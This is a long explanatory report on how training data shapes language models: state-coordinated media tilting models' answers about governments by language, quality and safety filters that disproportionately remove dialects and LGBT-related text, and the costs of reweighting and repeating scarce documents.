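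The effect also crossed languages. Training on scripted news changed answers most in simplified Chinese, the script of the training documents, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, more weakly, Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less. This fits the idea that a model stores some of what it learns with the tokens it learned it from.

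The main findings held up when the researchers trained fewer of the model's parameters and when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a smaller, newer model. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese weakened the effect. The size of the effect is harder to extrapolate to commercial models. Each example contained at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 of them total about 3.3 million at most, which is tiny by pretraining standards. But the model was trained on them last, and recent examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. The same articles scattered through trillions of tokens might have much less effect, though a commercial model's training data may repeat the same official phrases thousands of times.

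### The same question in two languages

If a model's Chinese answers draw mainly on Chinese text, a commercial model trained on state-coordinated media should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the preregistered fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English. The team translated the answers so that the assistants could not tell the original language. On 70 questions about China, the assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

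The team then had language models do the judging, which allowed it to test more models and questions. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable to China in these shares of comparisons:

| Model | More favourable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Within each company's pair, the larger model had the bigger gap, so scale alone did not fix the problem. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This counts against the simplest benign explanation, that models are more complimentary about everything in Chinese. Training data in which Chinese media covers friendly governments favorably would produce this result.

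DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, answered questions about China more favourably than GPT-4o 99% of the time, in both English and Chinese. Skewed web text produces a bias that varies with the language, but a developer working under the government's direct control can evidently produce a much more uniform one.

The fifth study used questions from real users, because researchers' questions may not resemble what people ask. It took 822 questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 more from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Only 30% of the Chinese-language political requests in WildChat sought information or an opinion. Half asked ChatGPT to write something, typically a school essay or a text for work, so a model's slant can pass into documents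 that carry the user's name.

### From China to 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one of its official languages. One country's media therefore probably dominates a model's training data in that language. Polish meets this condition, for example, but Spanish does not. The team asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, institutions and leaders, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

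In countries with less press freedom, models were more likely to favour the government when asked in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or the local language produced the more critical answer. Results were much the same with other measures of press freedom, and with Spanish in place of English. The pattern disappeared when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so a general tendency towards politeness in a language such as Turkmen would not explain it.

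This is still a correlation between countries, which differ in more than their media. Part of the difference could come from critical journalism in free countries, where the press competes for readers with bad news, rather than from state media elsewhere. Press freedom may also correlate with how much text a language has online. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest where a language is scarce in the training data and one institution supplies a lot of consistently worded text. That institution could also be a public health authority, whose text few people would want to filter out. A smaller study of official vaccine schedules pointed to a similar influence from such authorities.

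Because small languages have few documents, curators who want better coverage of them often repeat all the documents in such a language (see "How are existing documents reweighted?"). State media supplies a sizeable share of the pages in several of these languages, as the first section noted, so repeating everything would also repeat the government's share.

### How strong is the case?

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the results of each study have other possible explanations, some of them benign. Chinese authors may write warmly about China without prompting from the state, which would explain the effect of ordinary web pages in the Llama experiment and part of the gap between languages. Official phrases could reach a commercial model through foreign newspapers that quote them. The argument rests on the combined evidence, which no rival explanation covers equally well. The text is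 in the crawl, the models have memorised some of it, adding it to a model changes the answers in the expected direction, and commercial models show the tilt where the theory predicts it.

Nobody knows how much of the 75.3% result is due to scripted news. Political sentiment in the wider Chinese web, censorship and post-training could each account for some of it. Measuring the effect of scripted news would require a commercial model trained on the same data without state-coordinated media, which only the companies could build.

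Most of the original tests also used models that companies have since replaced. Waight and colleagues collected the GPT-3.5 answers for their human raters in November 2023, and the other GPT and Claude models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. They have since replicated the results on memorised phrases, on Chinese and English answers, and on the 37 countries, using the newest models available when they published the paper in May 2026. The pattern has thus persisted across several generations of models, although the experiment that shows cause and effect still relies on two small ones. Companies could also close the gap between languages without addressing its cause, for instance by having a model translate every question into English before answering. Users would then see consistent answers, and any influence on the English answers would be harder to detect.

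### What censorship leaves out

Besides scripting news, governments delete criticism or frighten people out of writing it. Criticism that was never written, or was deleted before a crawler found it, leaves no trace in a corpus.

A made-up example shows why this limits what filters can do. Suppose people in some country write 100 pages in support of a policy and 100 against it. Censors delete 80 of the critical pages, and the government places 50 scripted articles in support. A crawler finds 150 pages in favour and 20 against, so the stance score from the previous section is (150 − 20)/170, or 0.76. A perfect filter that removes every scripted article lowers the score only to (100 − 20)/120, or 0.67, while the pages people originally wrote would score 0.

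A curator could count each surviving critical page five times and bring the score back to 0. But the 20 surviving pages are the ones that censors overlooked or tolerated, probably the mildest of the original 100, so the strongest objections to the policy would still be missing. The curator also couldn't know from the corpus that five was the right multiple, since that depends on how many pages the censors deleted.

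Differences in access also favor state media. State outlets do not depend on subscriptions and often leave their articles free to read. Many independent newspapers have put theirs behind paywalls, and the *New York Times* has sued to keep AI companies from using its work without payment. These decisions are reasonable for each publisher, but together they make government news easier for a crawler to collect than the reporting that might contradict it.

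### Data made for export

Waight and colleagues believe the influence they measured was mostly an unintended by-product of messages the Chinese government had aimed at its own citizens. They warn that governments now have a reason to write for models on purpose.

The Chinese government has launched a plan to produce high-quality training data and export it, according to *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026), a *New York Times* report. 三立新聞網's *紐時：中國輸出AI數據 北京論述影響全球知識體系*, a Taiwanese broadcaster's summary of that report, adds that China is offering datasets to developing countries and that the state is organising the labelling and merging of data now scattered across many owners. Experts it cites fear that official narratives will spread with the data.

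The plan also has economic motives. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up just 1.3% of the world's web content, and the government wants to build national datasets by 2028. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) links the effort to AI Plus, a strategy for spreading AI through Chinese industry. With American restrictions on technology in place, data looks like a "more winnable" contest (Chen, 2026, *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*). Because so little online text is in Chinese, China would have good reason to produce more even if it had no political message to spread.

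*Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a curated collection meant to improve how models handle Chinese. The selection of its contents also serves to keep the data politically acceptable. A foreign developer who trained a model on such a corpus would improve the model's Chinese but also bring in the results of censorship. China's legal rules for training data, covered in "What do governments require of training data?", push its own developers towards similar choices.

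It is too early to tell how many foreign developers will use the exported data, or how it will affect their models. Developers who adapt an existing model with the data would be adding it late in training, as in the Llama experiment, where a few thousand articles were enough to change the model's answers. An exported dataset is at least labeled with its maker's name, so a developer can inspect it or turn it down, whereas a government script on a machinery company's website isn't labeled with its source.

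## What do quality and safety filters remove?

Quality and safety filters work on the text itself, unlike a list of blocked sites. They do not take an author's dialect, occupation or politics as an input, but they can still remove a larger share of some groups' text than others', because groups differ in what they write about and how they write.

A quality filter starts with texts that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles, books or clear explanations. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer turns every document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then trains a small classifier to tell the good texts from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores each page in the crawl by the estimated probability that it came from the good set, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest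 scores. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which extends one such classifier to many languages, keeps the top 10%.

### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a crawl holds 9,000 pages by group A and 1,000 by group B, each scored from 0 to 100. Group A's pages average 50 and group B's average 45. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about 31% of group B's pages score above group A's average.

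| Threshold | A's pages kept | B's pages kept | B's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 40 | 7,572 | 691 | 8.4% |
| 50 | 4,500 | 309 | 6.4% |
| 62.5 | 951 | 40 | 4.0% |

The gap between the groups' average scores stays at five points, but it has a larger effect as the threshold rises, because the few pages that score above a high threshold come disproportionately from group A. The last threshold keeps about 10% of all pages. It removes 89% of A's pages and 96% of B's, which cuts B's share of the dataset by more than half.

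The groups could be newspaper columnists and tenants who post on forums. If tenants support rent control more often than columnists do, the filter lowers the share of text that supports it, although nobody chose that outcome.

### The C4 word blocklist

The simplest safety filter is a list of banned words. For its C4 corpus, Google dropped every page that contained any word on a list first compiled to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this step. The filter cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, removing 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. A long document has more chances to contain a banned word, and the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed.

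Only 31% of a sample of the removed documents belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among mentions of identity, those of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a small sample of removed documents that the team read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage. In these cases, the list mostly removed what it was meant to remove, but it also removed ordinary writing about a contested political question.

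Dodge and colleagues also used a classifier trained on tweets and census data to sort documents by dialect. The list removed 42% of documents in African American Language, a variety of English, with its own grammar, that many African Americans speak. It removed 32% of documents in English associated with Hispanic Americans and 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans.

### Whose writing counts as good?

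To learn what a quality classifier favours, researchers have to score text whose origins they know, whereas they can guess a blocklist's effects by reading it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from its published description. The filter's examples of high-quality text were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The team used the rebuilt filter to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools, then matched each newspaper to public data on its school and neighbourhood.

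Papers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score was one percentage point higher for schools with twice the local home values, or with four times as many students. The study's coefficients imply a combined gap of about 12 points between a school in a fully urban county and one in a fully rural county, if the urban school also had four times the students, four times the local home values, and 60% college graduates in its area instead of 20%. But all the factors in the analysis together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

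Subject and style affected the scores more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a score by five points. So a tenant's own account of a rent increase would tend to score below a columnist's analysis of rent control. The scores had no clear relation to accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same.

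Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher. This does not show that the filter responds to political opinions, because those counties tend to be more urban and better educated, and the main analysis left out how they voted. Corpora that different teams filtered in different ways do lean the same way politically (see "How is the political leaning of a corpus measured?").

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They used those pages to identify each site's topic and location, whether a person or an organisation ran it, and the occupations of individual owners. They then ran another page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English.

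A filter that removes the lowest-scoring 10% of pages would remove about 10% from every occupation if scores were unrelated to occupation. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages, while 38% of news correspondents' pages ranked in the top tenth. The texts used as examples of good quality explain much of this pattern. When those examples came only from Wikipedia, the pages of sopranos, conductors and composers were among the highest-scoring. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality filters act as topic filters.

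The filters generally gave individuals higher scores than organisations. The team had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Many low-scoring company pages were short and repetitive, and some were little more than lists of products.

The filters for English removed pages from some regions more often than others. One of them removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, although every page had already passed a looser test for English. Some of the low-scoring pages mixed English with another language. Others contained English text with unfamiliar names, which the filter misclassified as a foreign language.

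### African American Language under 16 filters

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language with the dialect classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used. The highest share was 0.18%, in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. The share was about 0.03% in FineWeb, a large web corpus, and about thirty times lower, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational.

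By the team's counts, the C4 blocklist removed 37% of the documents in African American Language, close to the earlier figure. But these documents made up only 0.11% of C4 before the blocklist, so most of the shortage must have come from the crawl or from C4's other filters.

Three native speakers with training in linguistics then read 1,054 of the C4 documents. They found no features of the dialect in most of the texts that the classifier had assigned to it. The classifier was least accurate when it was most confident. The readers confirmed 45% of the texts it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the unconfirmed texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The removal rates of 42% and 37% therefore cover both real dialect and pages that only share some of its vocabulary.

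Even the confirmed texts were often poor examples. The readers judged that 51% of those in the final version of C4 were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these looked machine-generated, and some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media to sell things. About 12% of the documents the classifier found in C4 overlapped with hip-hop lyrics, which are authentic but differ from everyday speech. The readers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, though they agreed on which ones no more often than chance.

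The team tested filters directly on equal numbers of documents in African American Language and in mainstream English from RedPajama-v2. Of 16 filters for quality, toxicity and language, 13 gave the mainstream documents higher average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia among their examples of good text. Dialect may not explain the whole gap, because the mainstream documents were also longer and may have covered different subjects, and both length and subject can affect quality scores.

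Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and lyrics, but few such transcripts are online. A looser filter would keep more of the dialect text in a crawl, though much of it would be lyrics and imitations.

### Why developers filter anyway

Filtering improves results on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models, with 350 million parameters, on the top-scoring part of a web crawl, using five different good sets and a range of thresholds. Accuracy on a benchmark of school science questions generally rose as the threshold became stricter, except that the strictest filtering lowered accuracy when the good set consisted of mathematical web pages.

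For four of the five good sets, stricter filtering at first made models better at predicting the good texts, then made them worse. For two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good texts less well than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. These results do not fit the common explanation that filtering selects text resembling the good set, because stricter filtering should then keep improving prediction.

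The way the classifier works explains this. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability of document *x* in the good set and *w*(*x*) its probability in the web crawl. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each gives the score

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) / (*g*(*x*) + *w*(*x*)).

A document scores well if it is much more probable in the good set than in the crawl, even if it is not typical of the good set. Text that resembles most of the crawl scores badly, even if it comes from the good set. Because much of the crawl is noise, Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters help more by removing bad text than by selecting text that resembles the good set.

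They also showed that a model trained on filtered text can be more accurate than one trained on the good set itself. To get a good set large enough to train on, they used a filter to select 20% of the crawl. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the same set to train a new classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% of that classifier's selection reached 53.8%.

These gains are easier to show on benchmarks than elsewhere. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) trained French and English models on text selected for clear and accurate writing instead of educational value. The models did better than comparable ones when a language model judged their prose, but worse on benchmarks. The paper also found that quality filters tend to give very high scores to test questions that have leaked onto the web. A stricter filter could therefore raise a model's benchmark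 results partly by increasing the share of test questions in its training data.

### Could a filter spare dialects?

If filters help by removing noise, they should not need to remove dialects, since a conversation in African American Language is not noise. They may do so anyway, because the formula gives a low score to text that is rarer in the good set than in the crawl. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of the crawl but only 0.01% of the good set. If nothing else about the text matters, its score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.09. Raising the dialect's share of the good set to 0.1% would raise the score to 0.5, which might still be too low for a filter that keeps only the top 10%.

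Loosening the threshold for everyone would also help, but it would lose some of the benchmark gain, because accuracy in most of the experiments kept rising as the threshold tightened.

A curator could instead rank pages within each group. Keeping the top 10% of each group's pages would leave group B with its original 10% share. *propella-1* (2026) found that one pipeline gave noticeably different kinds of content in six European languages, and recommends separate thresholds for different languages. The Olmo 3 team already ranks pages within topics, so a home inspector's page is not ranked against a historian's.

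Ranking within dialects is harder, because the curator must first identify the dialect. Choosing the documents that the existing classifier labels with the highest confidence would yield the fewest real examples. Neither Nait Saada and colleagues nor Deas and colleagues trained models on text filtered this way, so the effect of such filtering on accuracy is uncertain. Benchmarks might also not measure the benefit, since they probably contain little African American Language.

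### Hateful text and the people it targets

Quality filters cannot replace safety filters. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentions real people. A quality filter that used pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those flagged by word lists or toxicity classifiers. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after filtering than before.

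The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The toxicity classifier behind the Dolma corpus removed 0.9% and 0.3%. The gap was much smaller for Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, which removed 0.13% and 0.11%. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from removing pornography, which some of the filters are meant to do.

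Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist had flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people described as cisgender, meaning not transgender. A list made up mainly of racist and misogynist slurs had flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people than of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the sample contains only flagged sentences, these results do not show how much more often filtering removes mentions of transgender people from a whole corpus.

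Two students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that filters had flagged. One of those sentences described the characters in a drama, including a drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The sample included many sentences chosen because automated systems disagreed about them, so the filters probably look worse here than they would on a random sample. The filters also missed some hateful text. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, a newer safety model classed 2,948 as toxic or demeaning.

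### What a model loses without toxic text

A model trained on little hateful text may be worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which toxicity filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas. Li, Chen and colleagues then trained versions of a small Olmo model on about 20 billion tokens from C4, plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, up to a quarter of the data. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it distinguished toxic statements from harmless ones.

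The models also wrote more toxic text when the researchers did nothing to prevent it. That changed once they applied methods for suppressing toxicity. One of these, steering, shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text while the model writes. Perspective rated the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
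| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Training on preference data | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |

Li and colleagues argue that a model with enough examples of toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, which makes it easier to suppress without harming other abilities. Under steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher proportions. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

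Another option is to keep toxic documents but label them during training, then use the non-toxic label to prompt the finished model. In the same comparison, two versions of this method reduced toxicity to 22 and 19 on the prompts in the table. On a second set of prompts, they barely improved on the model trained only on C4.

The Olmo models had only about a billion parameters and little training data by current standards, so the best proportion could be quite different for a large model. The added posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, so they probably changed the mix of political opinions as well as the amount of abuse. Li and colleagues measured toxicity and general ability, but a curator who kept such text would also need to check how it affected the model's political answers.

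## How are existing documents reweighted?

A filter can only keep or remove a document. Suppose a corpus has three columns against rent control for every one in favour. A curator who wants equal shares could drop two-thirds of the columns against, include each column in favour three times, or use every column once but give those in favour three times the weight in training. All three methods produce the same ratio, but they have different drawbacks.

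Developers can give a column more influence by multiplying its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Tripling a column's loss triples its contribution to that adjustment. On average, this has about the same effect as showing the column three times and takes a third of the computing, but one large adjustment is cruder than three small ones at different points in training. The developers discussed below drop and repeat documents instead.

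### What equal shares would cost

The weight of each document is its group's target share divided by the group's observed share:

*w* = target share / observed share.

The most lopsided dataset in the political audit described earlier was Olmo 3's example answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,289 left-leaning and 523 right-leaning documents in a sample of them, or 86.28% and 13.72% of the two combined. To give each side half the total weight, each left-leaning document needs a weight of 0.5/0.8628, or 0.58, and each right-leaning one needs 0.5/0.1372, or 3.64. A right-leaning document then counts 6.29 times as much as a left-leaning one.

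Unequal weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one, because a few documents supply much of the total. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted documents that would estimate an average about as precisely. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of documents. Here it is 3,812²/8,051, or about 1,805, so reweighting reduces the effective size by more than half. Dropping documents instead would discard 2,766 left-leaning documents (84%) and leave 1,046 in total. Reweighting therefore loses less, but with either method the model has only the same 523 right-leaning documents to learn from.

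The cost depends heavily on how far the target is from the data:

| Data and target | Relative weight of a right-leaning document | Political documents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers, equal shares | 6.29 | 3,812 | 1,805 |
| Example answers, 40% right-leaning | 4.19 | 3,812 | 2,407 |
| Dolma 3 pretraining corpus, equal shares | 1.77 | 28,456 | 26,243 |

Equal shares would therefore reduce the effective sample size a little in the pretraining corpus and a lot in the example answers. The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because it measures how precisely a sample estimates an average, not how much a neural network learns from it.

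Reweighting also magnifies labelling errors. In the audit's test on news articles, a fifth of the classifier's right-leaning labels were wrong. At that rate, about 105 of the 523 documents would be mislabelled, and together they would count as much as 660 left-leaning ones. Errors in the left-leaning labels matter too, because in some of those answers an assistant seems to be declining to stereotype a group. Reducing the weight of left-leaning answers might therefore produce an assistant that declines less often.

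### How much repetition is safe?

A model can get better at predicting a document by learning patterns that many documents share, such as how arguments about rent control usually go, or by memorising the document's exact wording. After several passes over the document, it has learned most of the shared patterns, so further improvement comes mainly from memorising. Its predictions of the repeated text keep improving while its predictions of new text stall and then get worse, which is called overfitting. A model that has memorised 523 answers might recite them without being able to apply their outlook to a new question.

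Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, put a price on repetition. They trained models on *U* different tokens, repeated until the total reached *D*, and found the amount of fresh text, *F*, that would have produced an equally good model in one pass. The average value of a repeated token is then

(*F* − *U*) / (*D* − *U*),

which is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. On a second pass, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value fell to one half after four or five passes when the model saw up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it saw 300.

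Too much repetition can be worse than none. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text did worse. Some older formulas do not allow for this. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) explains that they treat the *k*th pass over *n* documents as equivalent to *n*δ^(*k*−1) fresh ones, where δ is less than 1. The total can never exceed *n*/(1 − δ), so under these formulas extra passes eventually add almost nothing but never do harm. In that paper's experiments, a model that saw the same material too many times got worse.

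These limits apply to repeating an entire dataset. A curator who rebalances a corpus repeats only a small part of it, and that part can be repeated more times. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained more than 2,000 models on a limited amount of text, such as German, mixed with plentiful fresh text, such as English web pages. The best number of repeats for the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20. The fresh text seems to keep the model from relying on memorisation.

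Even 20 repeats may not give scarce text a large share of the training data. If there are *S* tokens of scarce text and training uses *D* tokens in total, a share *h* requires *hD*/*S* repeats. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters but only 1.9% for a model of 539 million parameters, which trained on far more text in total.

The best number of passes also depends on model size. When Chai and Xiong kept the amount of unique text fixed, the best number fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that repeating some mathematical text eight times instead of sixteen improved a model of 520 million parameters. The best number barely changes if developers can collect more text as their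 models grow, but the supply of columns on one side of a local dispute does not grow with the model. The models in these studies are much smaller than commercial ones, so a limit of 15 to 20 passes may be too high for a large assistant.

Repeating a small group of documents can also harm the model as a whole. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reserved 10% of the training tokens for repeated documents and varied only the number of repeats. The worst results came from a medium-sized set of documents repeated many times. At the most damaging setting, the largest model performed only as well as one trained without repetition using about two-thirds as much compute. Chai and Xiong found that repeats did more harm when they came one after another than when the same number were spread across training.

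By these standards, 6.29 repeats look safe for a few political documents in a large dataset. But when a document is repeated for more than one reason, the repeat counts multiply. Ettinger and colleagues already repeated some high-quality pages in Olmo 3's pretraining data up to seven times, the limit they set after experiments. Balancing left and right in that data would mean repeating a right-leaning page of that quality more than twelve times. All of these studies measured how well models predict new text, and none tested whether a model picks up a point of view from a few documents it sees many times.

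### Why equal totals are not enough

Ceron and colleagues found that left- and right-leaning documents differ partly in subject. Applying a single weight to all right-leaning documents therefore adds most to the topics that right-leaning writers already cover.

The totals in the table below come from Olmo 3's example answers, but the split into three topics is invented. The last column gives the weight each right-leaning document would need, relative to a left-leaning one, to balance its topic.

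| Topic | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Right-leaning × 6.29 | Weight needed within topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and transgender rights | 1,600 | 20 | 126 | 80 |
| Taxes | 1,600 | 180 | 1,132 | 8.9 |
| Religion | 89 | 323 | 2,031 | 0.28 |
| Total | 3,289 | 523 | 3,289 | |

Giving right-leaning answers a weight of 6.29 makes the left and right totals match exactly, but left-leaning answers on gay and transgender rights still outnumber right-leaning ones by almost 13 to 1. On religion, the right-leaning majority grows from fewer than 4 to 1 to almost 23 to 1. A model trained on this data could learn mostly one side's view of each subject, even though the data passes a test of overall balance.

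Curators therefore have to set weights within topics, where there are fewer documents. Each of the 20 right-leaning answers on gay and transgender rights would have to count 80 times to balance the 1,600 on the other side. That is far beyond any limit in the studies above, and it would give the topic's 1,620 documents an effective sample size of 79. A curator could instead repeat the 20 answers 16 times and keep only 320 of the other 1,600. This would balance the topic within the repetition limit, but the model would train on only 340 different answers instead of 1,620.

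A curator who balances documents about taxes as a whole may leave the separate disputes over income tax and carbon tax each unbalanced. Treating them as separate topics matches opposing arguments better, but it leaves fewer documents in each topic, and some topics will have none on one side. Reweighting can't correct that because there are no documents to give more weight.

### Giving small languages a larger share

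Developers of multilingual models have long faced the same problem on a larger scale. Their usual tool is temperature sampling, which gives a language with *n* tokens a share of the training data proportional to

*n*^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 every language keeps its natural share, and at α = 0 all languages get equal shares. (The temperature is 1/α.) Suppose one language has 99% of the text and another has 1%. With α = 0.3, their shares are in the ratio 99^0.3 to 1, or about 3.97 to 1, so the small language rises from 1% to about 20%. With α = 0.5 it rises to 9%, and with α = 0.7 to about 4%.

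If training uses as many tokens as the corpus contains, raising a small language's share from 1% to 20% means repeating its text 20 times, which is at the limit of what Sedova and colleagues found useful. The UniMax method avoids this by capping the number of repeats and dividing the remaining training tokens equally among the larger languages.

No value of α has become standard. A survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, lists 0.3 for the multilingual models XLM-R and mT5 and 0.7 for the earlier mBERT. The more recent mmBERT lowered α from 0.7 to 0.3 during training. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a model for 46 languages, used 0.5 for every language except English. In its first training stage, Russian still made up 4.7% of the tokens and Yiddish 0.05%. The number of languages matters as much as α. With α = 0.3, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*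 (2026) gave English 19% of a mixture of 12 languages but under 6% of a mixture of 200.

Giving smaller languages extra weight can make a model worse in larger ones. The developers of Gamayun, an open multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters, tried temperature sampling and UniMax. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), both methods helped smaller languages but made the model noticeably worse in large ones. The team cared more about the large languages, so it did not give the small ones extra weight.

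The quality of the extra text also matters. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 25 to 400 languages, always with the same amount of English. Adding languages did little harm when the non-English languages kept their natural proportions. With temperature sampling at α of about 0.3, the models got worse at predicting text in the larger languages as the number of languages grew. The paper attributes this partly to noisy text in the smallest languages, which temperature sampling repeats the most. English benchmark scores were also about seven points lower with temperature sampling, but this is harder to interpret because the gap was already there with 25 languages, when the two models predicted English text equally well.

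*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach to training TildeOpen, an open model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. The team repeated text in smaller languages no more than about 2.5 times. This raised Latvian from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion while English stayed at 397 billion, so the ratio of English to Latvian fell from about 41:1 to 17:1. Languages had roughly equal shares in the first 7.5% and the last 25% of training, and shares closer to their natural proportions in between.

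Human reviewers found that in some smaller languages TildeOpen made less than a tenth as many errors per 100 words as Google's Gemma 2, a model of similar size. TildeOpen also beat its rivals on tests of grammar and reading comprehension, but it scored about 60% on translated general-knowledge questions, compared with about 69% for the best rival. The gains can't all be attributed to reweighting, because the team also designed a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to treat its main languages evenly. The changing proportions may have contributed little, since Foroutan and colleagues found that introducing languages in stages made no lasting difference, although they varied the early part of training and not the end.

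Raising a language's share of the training data increases the share of all its text, including slanted text. If state media wrote 10% of the pages in the small language above, raising the language from 1% to 20% of training would raise the state's text from 0.1% to 2% of the total, though it would still be 10% of the pages in that language. Bergmanis and colleagues tried to deal with such text before mixing. After blocking websites known for Russian propaganda, they still found anti-Ukrainian material, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. Filtering by subject also removes independent reporting on the war, so it reduces the propaganda but does not restore a balance of views.

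### Letting small models choose the mixture

Temperature sampling sets every share with one number. For topics and sources, many developers choose the shares by experiment, as the Olmo 3 team did with its very small trial models. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three trial models for each group of documents, plus three more, which makes 75 for Olmo's 24 web topics. Each trial model has about 30 million parameters. The team fits a separate formula for each test to predict a model's score from its training mixture.

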